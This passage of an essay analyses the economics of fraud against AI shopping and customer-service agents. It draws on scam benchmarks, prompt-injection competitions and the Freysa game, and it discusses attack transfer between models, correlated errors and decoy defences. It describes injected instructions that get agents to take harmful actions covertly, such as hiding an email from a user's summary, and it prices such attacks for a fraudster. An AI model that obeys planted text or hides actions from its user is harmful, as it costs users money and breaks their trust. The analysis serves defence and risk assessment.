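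Businesses also use agents, and a dishonest customer can try to talk one into a refund or an upgrade he isn't entitled to. In *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, Zhang (2025) wrote 100 such attempts across ten kinds of customer service and tried them on five models. Two of the five, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, also judged whether each reply, including their own, gave the customer what he wanted.

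After adjusting for differences between scenarios and judges, Zhang put the success rate at 26.5% for DeepSeek v3.2, 22.5% for GPT-5, 14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-4o and 6.5% for Claude Opus 4.1. The kind of business made more difference than the model. Attempts succeeded about 56% of the time against airline support and 28% against a hotel front desk, but at most about 6% against a second-hand marketplace or a healthcare portal. The ranking could easily change with a different set of scripts, because there were only ten attempts per business on average.

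Even a low success rate may make fraud worthwhile for the customer, because an attempt takes a few minutes and he can try again. If each attempt had a 14% chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in five would be 53%. In practice, an agent that has refused a request once is probably more likely to refuse it again. A company can also limit repeat requests, and it usually knows who the customer is, which makes this fraud riskier than running an anonymous fake shop.

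Zhang's agents had no tools and gave only one reply, so the most they could do was promise a refund. The models date from 2025, and the test wasn't given to human staff, although human customer service workers also make exceptions they shouldn't. Newer agents may instead refuse refunds they should give. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* discusses a model running a simulated vending business with a narrow instruction to make money, and recommends that people review an agent's refund denials above a set value. A business that makes its agent stricter about false claims will also turn away some customers who deserve their money back.

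### What a success rate is worth

The results below are for a fraudster facing the rates from ScamWorld who, as before, keeps $40 from each success and pays 10 cents to reach an agent and $5,000 to find a deception.

| Success rate | Where it comes from | Average gain per agent | Agents needed to recover $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Payment scams after a warning | $0.70 | 7,143 |
| 11% | Most resistant model | $4.30 | 1,163 |
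| 22% | Average of all six models | $8.70 | 575 |
| 35% | Least resistant model | $13.90 | 360 |

The choice of model changes the fraudster's break-even point about threefold, and the warning changes it far more. If he can reach as many agents as he likes, the fraud is profitable at all of these rates. At 10 cents per agent and $40 per success, he would lose money only if fewer than 0.25% of agents fell for it.

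An average over 363 sites is also a poor guide to the site a fraudster would use against agents. Scammers designed these sites to deceive people. Someone targeting agents could test several pages and launch only the best, which might resemble the 13 sites that fooled every model. If that page worked on 80% of agents, the fraudster would need to reach only 157 of them. This is one reason laboratory rates could be too low.

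These rates are also too high as estimates of what users lose, because every ScamWorld run began on a scam site or an honest control, whereas most real shopping never involves a scam. Suppose that one shopping task in 1,000 leads an agent to a fake shop. If 22% of those scams succeed, the agent makes one bad purchase in about 4,500 tasks, and at $40 per purchase, the average loss is less than a cent per task. The figure of one in 1,000 is invented, and the true one depends on how well search engines and browsers filter out fake shops before an agent sees them. The companies that run shopping agents could measure it from their own records, but none appears to have published it.

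Agents may behave differently in a laboratory setting. Gemini 3.8 Flash speculated in 70% of its runs that it was in a test. Removing every run in which a model mentioned this possibility changed no model's rate by more than 8 percentage points. This suggests that the broad range of rates is reliable, but small differences between models may not be.

Finally, a commercial product puts controls between the model's decision and the user's money. *AI browsers fall for scams and phishing, security researchers say* reports that when the Australian technology site iTnews tried shopping with Comet, the browser filled the basket but would not enter payment details or complete the order. Comet had earlier bought a watch from Guardio's fake Walmart. Wu and colleagues' agents had no such control, and the study counted deceptions only up to the moment of payment, before any bank could refuse or reverse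 it.

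## What a working attack costs and whether it carries over to other models

The earlier examples used a guess of $5,000 for F, the fixed cost of finding a deception. For prompt injection, the best evidence on this cost comes from public competitions in which AI companies and government institutes pay people to attack agents, and every attempt is counted.

### Twelve attempts or two hundred

In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues reported in March 2026, 464 people tried to take control of agents by planting instructions in emails, web pages and files. The agents ran on 13 models in 41 scenarios, including shopping, finance and programming. In one scenario, the attacker had to get an assistant that was checking for urgent emails to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took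 the harmful action and gave its user no sign that anything was wrong. Of about 272,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded, or about one in 31.

Attackers succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, or one in 200 and about one in 12. At these rates, an attacker would need about 600 attempts against Opus and 34 against Gemini for a 95% chance of at least one success.

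Some of the difficulty came from having to hide the attack from the user. Counting all harmful actions, hidden or not, Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and Opus in roughly 2%. These higher rates are the better guide for a fraudster who receives an irreversible payment, since he may not care if the user finds out a minute later. A fraudster who is paid by card does care, because an early complaint makes it easier for the bank to return the money.

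For every model, successes rose roughly in line with attempts, so a fraudster could expect twice the money to bring about twice as many successes. If attackers had been using up a small stock of weaknesses, successes would have slowed. The successes were not necessarily all new discoveries, because the count removed only exact duplicates, and an attack reused with a few words changed counted again. The curves for several models also steepened partway through, probably because participants had found something that worked widely.

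The $40,000 prize pool comes to $4.63 per success, or about 15 cents per attempt. At that rate, a success costs about $30 against Opus and less than $2 against Gemini. These figures are illustrations, not market prices, since people may also have competed for practice or reputation. If an attempt takes five minutes and the attacker's time is worth $20 an hour, a success costs about $330 against Opus and $20 against Gemini. A beginner's costs could be higher, because the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the attempts and successes.

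Even $330 is far below $5,000, but an average price is misleading if some attacks can't be bought at all. Attackers succeeded at least once in all 37 main-round scenarios against Gemini, but against Opus nobody succeeded in 24 of them, despite about 12,000 attempts in total. A fraudster who needs one particular action, such as a payment to a new recipient, could spend a lot attacking a robust model and get nothing.

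The participants also knew more than a real fraudster would. They could read the whole conversation up to the point where the agent met their text, and they knew exactly which action they had to cause. They faced fewer defences because the organisers had asked some companies to switch off their filters. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper limit for attacks that get only one exchange with the agent. A fraudster could learn how an agent behaves by rehearsing on a rented copy, but would not learn what is in a stranger's inbox. Not knowing the context matters less with a shopping agent, because its instructions are fairly easy to guess.

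An earlier and larger competition run by the same company, Gray Swan, produced a similar cost per successful attack. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts by almost 2,000 people against 22 models, with more than 62,000 successes and a prize pool of $171,800. One in 29 attempts succeeded, and the prize money came to about $2.77 per success. The similarity is partly a coincidence, because the models were older and many of the attackers talked to the agents directly instead of planting text for the agents to find.

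### A game that charged for every attempt

Competitors in these events paid nothing for an attempt, so they never had to decide whether another was worth the money. Freysa, a public game held in November 2024, charged players for each message they sent to an agent. The agent controlled a pot of cryptocurrency and had instructions never to give it away. According to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024), the first message cost $10, each later one cost 0.78% more than the one before, and 70% of the fees went into the pot. After 195 players had sent 482 messages, one of them won by persuading the agent to hand over the pot, by then worth $47,316.

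At those fees, 482 messages would have cost about $53,000, so the players as a group paid more than the winner received. Florêncio and Herley predict a similar result for phishing when anyone can join in. The programmer Simon Willison, in *0xfreysa/agent*, puts the price of a message by the end of the game at $444. A player needed an almost 1% chance of winning to justify paying that, and all 481 messages before the winning one had failed.

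The economics look much better for a fraudster than for Freysa's players. Rehearsing on a rented copy costs little, the price doesn't rise with each failure, and a deception that works on one agent may work on thousands, whereas Freysa's winner won the only prize. But the players had advantages too. Willison notes that the agent's instructions and source code were public, and the winner could keep the money without hiding from a bank or the police.

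### Results for the models of 2026

Developers now publish prompt-injection results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The number of attempts matters as much as the attack success rate. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Anthropic's figures for late 2025, and VentureBeat covers Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. TechFeed reports results for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on a newer Gray Swan test, which replaced one based on the 2025 competition because Claude models had almost stopped failing it. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's figures from August 2026.

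| Model | Test | One attempt | Several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Older Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10; 63% in 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted programming tasks | 0% | 0% in 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Newer Gray Swan test | 0.5% | 5.5% in 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Newer Gray Swan test | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 |
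| GPT-5.6 (three versions) | OpenAI's tests of planted instructions | 2.9% to 3.8% | not reported |

If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a 4.7% success rate on a single attempt would rise to 99% over 100 attempts. The actual figure for Opus 4.5 was 63%, presumably because attacks almost never work on some tasks but soon work on others. A fraudster who can choose among many tasks may therefore pay a steady price per success, as the competitors did, while one who needs a particular task gets less from each further attempt he pays for.

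An attack's chance of success depends heavily on what the agent is doing. Opus 4.6 never failed on the restricted programming tasks but fell for more than one attempt in six when it operated a screen. Anthropic's additional safeguards only lowered the 200-attempt figure from 78.6% to 57.1%. Yet when somebody invited the public to attack an email assistant running on the same model, all 6,000 attempts failed, and the computing cost about $500. Willison (2026), who described the challenge, concluded that the companies' training makes these attacks much harder. He still advised against using an agent where a successful attack could do irreversible damage, since a more skilled attacker might get through.

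Attacks also succeed less often in tests that use a fixed list than in tests where the attacker adapts. In the newer Gray Swan test, which uses 1,130 stored attacks, 0.5% of single attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded. VentureBeat reports that when an automated attacker adjusted its attempts to the model, the success rate on programming tasks was 7.0%, or 2.1% with safeguards. The tasks differed, so adaptation may not explain the whole gap, but the adaptive test is closer to what a fraudster who rehearses would do.

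Opus 5 has the best result for a shopping agent. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Anthropic's browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. This is a big improvement on earlier models, but with only 129 scenarios, the true share of vulnerable ones could still be as high as about 2%. Anthropic later described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on the newer Gray Swan test.

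These gains don't carry over to ordinary scams. In OpenAI's tests, planted instructions worked on Luna, the smallest version of GPT-5.6, 2.9% of the time. In ScamWorld, scams worked on Luna 11% of the time, even though it was the most resistant model. The two tests measure different things, but a fraudster targeting Luna would probably do better with a fake shop than with planted instructions.

Finding a working attack is getting cheaper. In *Agent Against Agent*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) spent about $20 on queries to the models they attacked, not counting the cost of running their own attacking software. Earlier automated methods could cost more than $100.

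### Attacks that carry over

A fraudster can afford an expensive search if the attack it finds works on many models. To measure how well attacks carry over, Dziemian and colleagues tried each of 2,679 successful attacks from their competition on nearly all the models.

Attacks carried over from robust models to weaker ones, but rarely the other way. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model and one of the weakest, never worked on Opus and worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but worked 25% to 64% of the time on other weak models. These rates may somewhat overstate transfer, because participants could adapt an attack that had worked on one model and submit it against another.

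Given this asymmetry, a fraudster can choose to search on Opus, which takes about 17 times as many attempts as searching on Gemini 2.5 Pro but is likely to produce an attack that works almost everywhere. In the earlier example of 100,000 agents in 20 groups, no fraudster would attack when each deception cost $50,000 to find. But if a deception found on one group works half as often on the other 19, he earns $7.90 per agent in the first group and $3.90 per agent in the rest, or $410,000 altogether. He has $360,000 left after paying for the search, so having 20 different models no longer protects anyone. Half is a cautious assumption for an attack found on the most robust model, since the attacks that beat Opus often did better than that on other models.

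An attack that works once won't always work again, even on the same model. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. The earlier examples assumed a lower success rate of one agent in five.

Some attacks also carried over from one task to another. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that between them worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models from several companies. Adapting them meant changing a sentence or a few words. Attacks this general were rare, and most of the successful ones seem to have been much more specific. The researchers found five families of near-identical attacks that carried over, including this one, with 117 attacks in all. The other four families covered between three and eight scenarios each.

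The 2025 competition had similar results. Attacks that beat robust models carried over well to other models, and models from the same company tended to share weaknesses. One adaptable attack worked in 58% of scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and in 33% on two models from other companies. The collected attacks also worked on two models that hadn't been in the competition.

A new generation of a model can resist many old attacks. Of the 2,679 attacks, 16% worked on Gemini 3 Pro, which also hadn't been in the 2026 competition, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. More than 400 attacks still worked on the newer model. A fraudster could try his old attacks on the new model in an afternoon, so an upgrade that stops most of them may cost him very little.

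A fraudster can practise unobserved on an open-weight model running on his own computer, but the attacks he develops may not work on closed models, which run on their developers' servers. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks that worked on Qwen, an open-weight model, but on none of the closed models they tested. The 95 are a selection, and other attacks on Qwen did beat some closed models. The most reassuring finding is that the most robust models resisted nearly everything that had worked on Qwen. A fraudster who wants to beat them probably has to practise on their developers' servers.

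For false news, transfer looks easier, since Wang and Saxena's best stories often worked on models from three companies.

### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Attacks might carry over to other models because models tend to make the same mistakes even when nobody is attacking them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that when two models both miss a question, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so random choice would have produced 33% agreement. On a second leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, models agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Having the same developer raised agreement by only 2 to 7 percentage points, so most of the similarity also exists between models from different companies, and buying from a rival supplier removes little of it.

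More recent tests had similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. If a company let several models vote on whether a shop was genuine, the only model that suspected fraud could be outvoted in the same way.

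A fraudster would most want a deception that fools every model, and comparing models in pairs can understate how often they all fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 leading models. On open-ended questions, such as mathematics and programming problems, all of the models failed together 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as expected from the correlation between pairs. On multiple-choice questions, there were almost none that every model got wrong.

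Exam questions are an imperfect guide to fraud because nobody writes them to exploit mistakes that models share. A fraudster can search for those mistakes, so he could find more overlap between models' mistakes than the exam questions show.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied the simplest defence, a second model that checks the first. If the two models accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the probability that both accept it is

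p₁ · p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from similar mistakes. In one set of tests on 15 open-weight models, pairing models from different families instead of the same family reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the models' verdicts, it rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

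The formula shows why diversity helps so little. Suppose a shopping agent and its checker each fall for 22% of scams, the average in ScamWorld. If their errors were independent, 4.8% of scams would fool both. With a correlation of 0.36, 11.0% would, and with 0.26, 9.3% would. If each model fell for only 11% of scams, 4.7% would fool both, even at the higher correlation. These correlations come from models judging factual claims rather than shops, so the numbers may differ for fraud. But a user choosing a checker should probably care more about how rarely it is fooled than about which company made it.

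### Agents that share a model but not everything else

The agents that people use run on a small number of models. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents and found that almost all relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. The index counts products, not users, but this finding fits the earlier estimate that three companies hold 80% of the market. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that 17 of the 20 businesses' agents it studied in detail used closed models. In its wider survey, 59% of agents used more than one model. Some teams kept an old model running because instructions written for it didn't work well on the new one.

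Two agents with the same model can respond very differently to the same fraud. The success rate depends on their instructions, as the one-sentence warning in ScamWorld showed, and on their tools. Dziemian and colleagues listed the three most successful strategies separately for agents that used tools, agents that wrote code and agents that operated a screen, and only one strategy appeared on more than one list.

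Agents that run on different models can also share a weakness if they use the same tools. Of the 30 agents in the index, 20 supported the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside programs. If a popular program that uses the standard returned false prices, agents from rival companies could all act on them. Changing an agent's model wouldn't help, because the program would still give it false prices.

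An agent's permissions determine how much a successful deception is worth. ChatGPT Agent asks its user to approve a checkout, so even if a fake shop deceives it, no money is lost provided that the user looks before agreeing. An agent on the same model with a saved card and no approval step could pay at once. In the earlier formula, permissions mainly change how many deceived agents pay and how much the fraudster takes from each. The cost of finding the deception stays the same.

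Different companies often control these parts. Staufer and colleagues describe HubSpot's agents, which use only OpenAI's models but let each business configure its own agent and decide which actions need approval. A deception that works on one business's agent may fail on another's, even though both use the same model. Split control also makes weaknesses harder to fix, since HubSpot can't retrain the model and OpenAI can't set every customer's approval rules.

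Consumer products are more uniform. People who shop with the same browser agent usually get the same model, instructions and tools, and differ mainly in their saved cards, spending limits and past conversations. A fraudster who pays for that product can test attacks on an agent very similar to his victims' agents. For fraud against shoppers, Forter's finding that one product placed 53% of agents' orders is therefore more worrying than the 80% share held by three model companies.

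## Whom a fraudster chooses when the victims are agents

A fraudster with a working deception still has to choose whom to use it on. When his victims are people, he spends much of his effort finding the few who will pay. The best-known account of how he finds them is about an email that nearly everyone recognises as a fraud.

### Why the emails mention Nigeria

In an advance-fee scam email, the sender, often posing as a lawyer or an official, asks for help moving a fortune out of his country and offers a share of it. Anyone who agrees has to pay a fee first, and then usually another. Herley found that 51% of the emails catalogued on one website named Nigeria as the source of the money, and another 34% named another West African country. Google was by then suggesting "Nigerian Scam" to people who typed "Nigeria", so Nigeria was a very poor choice for a fraudster who wanted as many replies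 as possible.

Herley argues that too many replies would make the fraud unprofitable, because somebody has to correspond with everyone who answers, and most of them will see through the story or lose their nerve before they pay. The fraudster can't tell in advance who is gullible, so he sends an email that only very gullible people will answer. Anyone who has seen the story before, looks it up or asks a relative drops out without taking up any of his time.

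Suppose a fraudster can send either of two emails to a million people. A believable one brings 5,000 replies, and 50 of those people eventually pay. An absurd one brings 200 replies, and 30 pay. Each victim sends $1,000, and handling each reply costs $20 in labour. The believable email costs $100,000 and brings in $50,000, while the absurd one costs $4,000 and brings in $30,000. By choosing the absurd email, he gives up 20 victims but avoids 4,780 people who would have replied without paying.

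But Herley had no data on which emails succeed. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* calls this perhaps the weakest point of his case. Beginners may send most of the "Nigerian" emails and earn very little, while a few better fraudsters do well with other stories. There are also simpler reasons to mention Nigeria. The first senders were presumably Nigerians, and their friends and relatives copied them, which would also explain why neighbouring countries come next in the list. Some victims also travel to check that the deal is real, and a Nigerian gang would struggle to stage a convincing meeting in another country. In one story, a gang received an American in government offices, with one member playing a minister.

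The same critique proposes testing Herley's explanation by finding out where the senders really live. If many were foreigners pretending to be Nigerian, that would favour the explanation, although they might also have picked Nigeria because people associate it with oil money and corruption.

Better evidence supports the broader claim that fraudsters screen people to save labour. In Mother Jones' *What I Learned Hanging Out With Nigerian Email Scammers* (2014), a scammer called Danjuma describes searching Facebook and dating sites for lonely women with money. Before he puts much work into winning a woman's trust, he finds out where she works and how much is in her account. A decade later, Gressel and colleagues interviewed workers in Southeast Asian scam compounds who screened people in much the same way.

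Cheap labour gives fraudsters less reason to screen their victims. In the example above, the believable email earns more than the absurd one once a reply costs less than about $4.17. Squire's models held a short sales conversation for about 1.5 cents, and at that price the believable email earns almost $50,000 and the absurd one $30,000. If Herley is right, fraudsters who automate their correspondence should therefore send more convincing emails to people. A fraudster who runs a fake shop for agents has even less reason to screen, because he does no work for an agent that leaves without buying.

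### Sceptics who report the shop

A sceptical agent can still reduce the fraudster's earnings by reporting him. Suppose a provider pools its agents' warnings and blocks a shop after 100 of them, and that, as in earlier examples, the deception works on one agent in five and earns an average of $7.90 per visit. If three-quarters of visiting agents raise a warning, the rate in ScamWorld, the shop reaches 133 agents and earns $1,053, far less than the $5,000 it cost to find the deception. If only one agent in ten raises a warning, the shop reaches 1,000 agents and earns $7,900.

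If providers pool warnings, the fraudster again has a reason to be selective. He would gain from keeping agents whose model reports suspected fraud away from his shop, and would prefer agents whose model buys or leaves without reporting. Without pooled warnings, sceptical agents are harmless to him, so he has no reason to keep them out.

### Learning to recognise a rare victim

Screening people takes skill as well as labour, and the skill matters most when viable victims are rare. Suppose one person in 100,000 is viable and a success brings in 100 times the cost of an attempt. A population of 200 million then contains 2,000 viable victims. On Herley's curves, a fraudster who can pick the viable person out of a pair 90% of the time can profitably attack only 0.19% of those victims, or about four people. At 95% accuracy he can attack about 70, and at 99% about 640.

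Herley estimates that a fraudster might need hundreds of past victims to learn to be right 99% of the time. Finding 200 by attacking people at random would take about 20 million attempts, which would cost $400 million at $20 each. Herley calls this a Catch-22, because only someone who has already found many victims can learn to find them. When victims are common, a fraudster can easily collect enough examples but needs them much less.

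He can't safely rely on guesswork either. Herley imagines a fraudster who thinks he is right 99% of the time but is actually right 90% of the time. The fraudster also expects a success to be worth 100 times the cost of an attempt when it is worth 20 times, and believes victims are ten times as common as they are. Each of these mistakes seems plausible for someone entering a new business, but together they reduce his takings to about 1/6,900 of what he expected.

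The fraudster can get the examples he lacks by rehearsing on a rented copy of an agent. If each run costs 50 cents, which is a guess, 1,000 runs cost $500. If the page works 22% of the time, those runs give him about 220 successes and 780 failures, which he can compare to learn which kinds of purchase the agent completes and which make it stop. He can do this before any real customer sees the shop, for roughly a millionth of what the same number of human victims would have cost in the example above.

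The fraudster can't learn everything about viability from the rehearsal, because Herley counts a target as viable only if the fraudster ends up with the money. If a rented copy of the agent pays with the fraudster's own card, he knows that the deception works, but not how many strangers let their agents pay without asking, or whether a bank will let hundreds of their payments through to the same new account. He still has to learn those things from real victims, which costs him money.

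### Choosing by model and permission

Danjuma wanted to know how lonely a woman was and how much money she had. Someone who defrauds agents would want to know which model an agent runs on, what its owner allows it to do, how much it can spend and where it gets its information. The owner's judgement matters only if the agent consults her.

An agent's model can determine whether a fraud succeeds. Manic (2026), in *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, reports a test that sent nine models on 6,156 Christmas shopping trips. The models bought a plainly fake deal on 37% of the trips, but Claude Opus never did. If every model had the same number of runs, the other eight bought it about 42% of the time on average. A fraudster offering that deal would earn nothing from Claude Opus users, however trusting they were, but plenty from careful people who had picked another model.

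A fraudster can't choose victims well by model alone when owners or businesses set up their agents differently. Litvak (2026) tested 11 models as email agents that had to decide whether incoming messages were safe, each with ten sets of standing instructions. Depending on the instructions, a single model let through anywhere from under 1% to 97% of phishing emails. Under the same instructions, one model could also reject ten times as many honest emails as another. A fraudster would therefore look for a popular combination of model and instructions, which a mass-market consumer product provides.

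How much a fraudster gains from deceiving an agent then depends on the agent's permissions. The invented cases below assume that the deception works on one agent in five and that the fraudster charges as much as the agent can spend.

| Owner | Agent's spending limit | Who approves the payment | Fraudster's average take per visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | $500 | Nobody | $100 |
| Gullible | $500 | The owner, who approves half | $50 |
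| Gullible | $50 | Nobody | $10 |
| Careful | $500 | The owner, who approves one in 20 | $5 |

An owner's caution protects her only when her agent asks for approval, so a careful owner can be a very good or very poor target depending on whether her agent asks. Wealthy people may be especially exposed, since they can afford higher limits and may be less willing to spend time approving small purchases. If a wealthy person's agent can pay without approval, the fraudster also faces one fewer obstacle.

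The University of Virginia's page describes a shopper who was half a second from pressing the buy button on a site selling Davines products when she noticed that the address read "davineas". An owner who leaves the purchase to an agent gives up that chance to notice the misspelling, so it would be missed unless the agent checked the address itself.

The fraudster can't look up the spending limit on a stranger's agent, but many owners probably keep a product's standard settings, which he can see by opening an account. If those settings require approval for every payment, most owners are poor targets. The provider therefore has more influence than the owners over who is worth defrauding.

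Anthropic's *Project Deal* offers indirect evidence that people's results depend on which model represents them. Anthropic had agents bargain over participants' belongings, and the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. In a parallel experiment, Anthropic varied which model represented each participant without telling them. Those represented by Claude Opus 4.5 got objectively better outcomes than those represented by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The bargaining was honest, so the experiment doesn't measure exposure to fraud.

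### Shops that wait for customers

An email fraudster has to write to strangers, nearly all of whom want nothing from him, while the owner of a fake shop can wait for people, or their agents, to come looking for something to buy. The shop's owner chooses a product or brand rather than a victim, and he does best where demand is high and the real seller is hard to find.

A British case from June 2026 is an example. The shoe and handbag retailer Russell & Bromley went into administration in January and no longer had its own website after the clothing chain Next took it over, but customers kept searching for the brand. According to TechSpot, the scam-checking service Ask Silver found that ChatGPT's shopping results included links to cloned Russell & Bromley shops, some with discounts of up to 80%, and to copies of the furnishings retailer Dunelm's website, which is still working. The fake shops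 took payment and delivered nothing. National Trading Standards, a British consumer-protection body, reports in *‘Poisoned’ AI models recommending scam websites to consumers* that AI recommendations were bringing such sites hundreds of visitors a day. OpenAI removed the fake shops from ChatGPT's search index, and Next was trying to have the Russell & Bromley copies taken down.

National Trading Standards attributes the links to poisoning, in which criminals plant pages in a model's training data. Ask Silver said only that this might have happened. The repair suggests that ChatGPT found the shops by searching the web, which is a simpler explanation. Removing a site from a search index wouldn't erase it from what a model had already learned.

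The victims in this case were people. ChatGPT supplied the links, but the shoppers looked at the sites and entered their own card details, so the fraudster had to get past both a model and a person. If an agent both finds the shop and pays, the fraudster only has to get past the model. For example, a shop with 300 human visitors a day would make six sales if one in 50 bought something. If the visitors were all agents and one in five bought something, it would make 60. Nobody has published the real purchase rate for the Russell & Bromley shops.

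How often AI services send shoppers to such places depends on the service and the question. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, reports a study in which Podqi, a company that protects brands against counterfeits, asked three services where to buy 151 brands. Risky sites appeared in 15% of answers from Perplexity, 8% from ChatGPT and 4% from Gemini. The services recommended the risky site in 57% of the answers that contained one, and warned the shopper in only 9%. Antipov (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*, a report on a Russian security news site, adds that questions about regional shops and international delivery led to risky sites 16% of the time, and that risky links appeared about half as often for well-known brands as for small ones. A fraudster who wants to exploit the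 models' most frequent errors would therefore copy a small brand or invent a regional branch of a larger one.

About 9% of the 6,795 answers contained a risky site, and roughly 5% of all answers recommended one. If an agent followed each of those recommendations and 22% of the sites deceived it, about one shopping task in 90 would end in a bad purchase. The previous estimate of one in 4,500 used an invented rate of contact with fake shops. But one in 90 is almost certainly too high for ordinary shopping, because Podqi wrote its own questions, including ones about alternative sellers, and counted abandoned addresses and sellers of suspected counterfeits as well as fake shops. The share of risky answers also fell from 12% to 7% between two rounds in the same month.

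The same study reached a wider audience in November, when CBS News warned that shopping agents often can't tell fake shops from real ones. Focal News' *AI Shopping Bots Can Be Fooled by Fake Online Stores* (2026), a local site's rewrite of that story, reports that Spokeo, a company that aggregates personal data, found 65 fake shops copying 60 brands, including Converse and L.L. Bean. It also reports Podqi's finding that more than 18% of answers drew on a fake, infringing or invalid site. Podqi's figure is twice the one Antipov gives, and it is unclear why. Spokeo counted shops and Podqi tested advice, so neither finding involved an agent buying anything. The ScamWorld tests are much better evidence for CBS's claim about agents.

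Some fraudsters may not need to build a convincing shop before a model sends people to it. For *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*, researchers at the security company Netcraft asked a model where to log in to 50 brands. Of the 131 addresses it gave, 34% didn't belong to the brand. Most of these were inactive or unregistered, so somebody else could have taken them over. If a model gives many users the same wrong address, whoever owns that address gets all of those visitors. The result is from 2025, and a model that looks up addresses on the live web should make fewer such mistakes.

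For now, most visitors to a shop that waits for customers will be people. *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (Bisaha, 2026) cites a retail federation's figure that 59% of American shoppers planned to use AI for their holiday shopping that weekend, but agents placed only about one Black Friday order in 6,150. If agents made up the same share of a fake shop's visitors, the shop would need 3.9 million visitors to get the 633 agents that the fraudster in the earlier example needs to break even. A deception that works only on agents is therefore a poor investment unless he can find a place where agents gather, but one that also works on people can pay for itself from the start.

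People are becoming easier to select, too. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) found that their software compiled an accurate profile of the target in 88% of cases, and that its automated emails did as well as a human expert's. Danjuma did this kind of research by chatting. Both people and agents are getting cheaper to attack, so a fraudster has little reason to give up either.

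### Decoy victims

Herley proposed defending against fraud by adding false targets that look promising but never pay. These make viable victims rarer, so the fraudster has to be more selective. In one of his examples, cutting the density of victims from one in 100 to one in 1,000 reduces the number of people defrauded about 45-fold, and cutting it from one in 100,000 to one in a million reduces it about 3,500-fold. Hobbyists known as scam-baiters already act as false targets by hand, drawing scammers into long conversations that lead nowhere.

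In the email example, the absurd email brought 200 replies, which cost $20 each to answer, and earned $30,000 from the 30 people who paid. If software sent another 1,300 gullible-sounding replies, answering all 1,500 would cost the fraudster $30,000, and he would make nothing. But if a model wrote his side of the correspondence at 1.5 cents per conversation, the 1,300 decoys would cost him about $20 in total.

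Decoy agents that visit fake shops have the same weakness. If an AI service recommends the shop and sends visitors for free, decoys cost the fraudster almost nothing, however many there are. If he pays 10 cents for each visit, 79 decoys would cancel the profit from one real agent. Decoys could hurt him badly only where visits are expensive. If competition had driven the price to $4 a visit, one decoy for every real agent would eliminate his profit, though the money would go to the search engine or website that sold him the visits.

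Decoys are more useful for gathering information. Jakobsson, a security researcher, designed an experiment around advertisements for used goods that cost as much as new ones or more, such as a camera that any shop would sell new for $750. Honest buyers have no reason to reply, so most replies come from scammers, and researchers can study how they work. Podqi gathered information about fake shops in a similar way, by sending questions as thousands of customers who had no intention of buying.

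Early warnings of fraud could become rarer as agents take over shopping. Ask Silver discovered the Russell & Bromley shops because people sent it sites they were unsure about. Someone whose agent shops for her may never see the site, so she may suspect nothing until the goods fail to arrive. Decoys could replace some of the lost warnings.

Suppose a provider sends one decoy shopper for every 100 real ones, asking for the same kinds of goods. On average, about 100 customers' agents would visit a fake shop before the first decoy did, and about 20 of them would buy something. The shop would have about a 0.2% chance of reaching its 633rd real agent without meeting a decoy. The decoy also has an easier job than a shopping agent because it only has to judge the site, and the ScamWorld models were much better at that than at refusing to pay.

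A scam-baiter has to act gullible well enough to fool a professional, but a provider's decoy can use the same model, tools and settings as its customers' agents, so the fraudster may be unable to tell them apart until the decoy fails to pay. If the decoy pays, the provider learns which bank handles the fraudster's money, as Levchenko and colleagues did when they placed test orders with spammers.

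## Getting the money out, and who bears the loss

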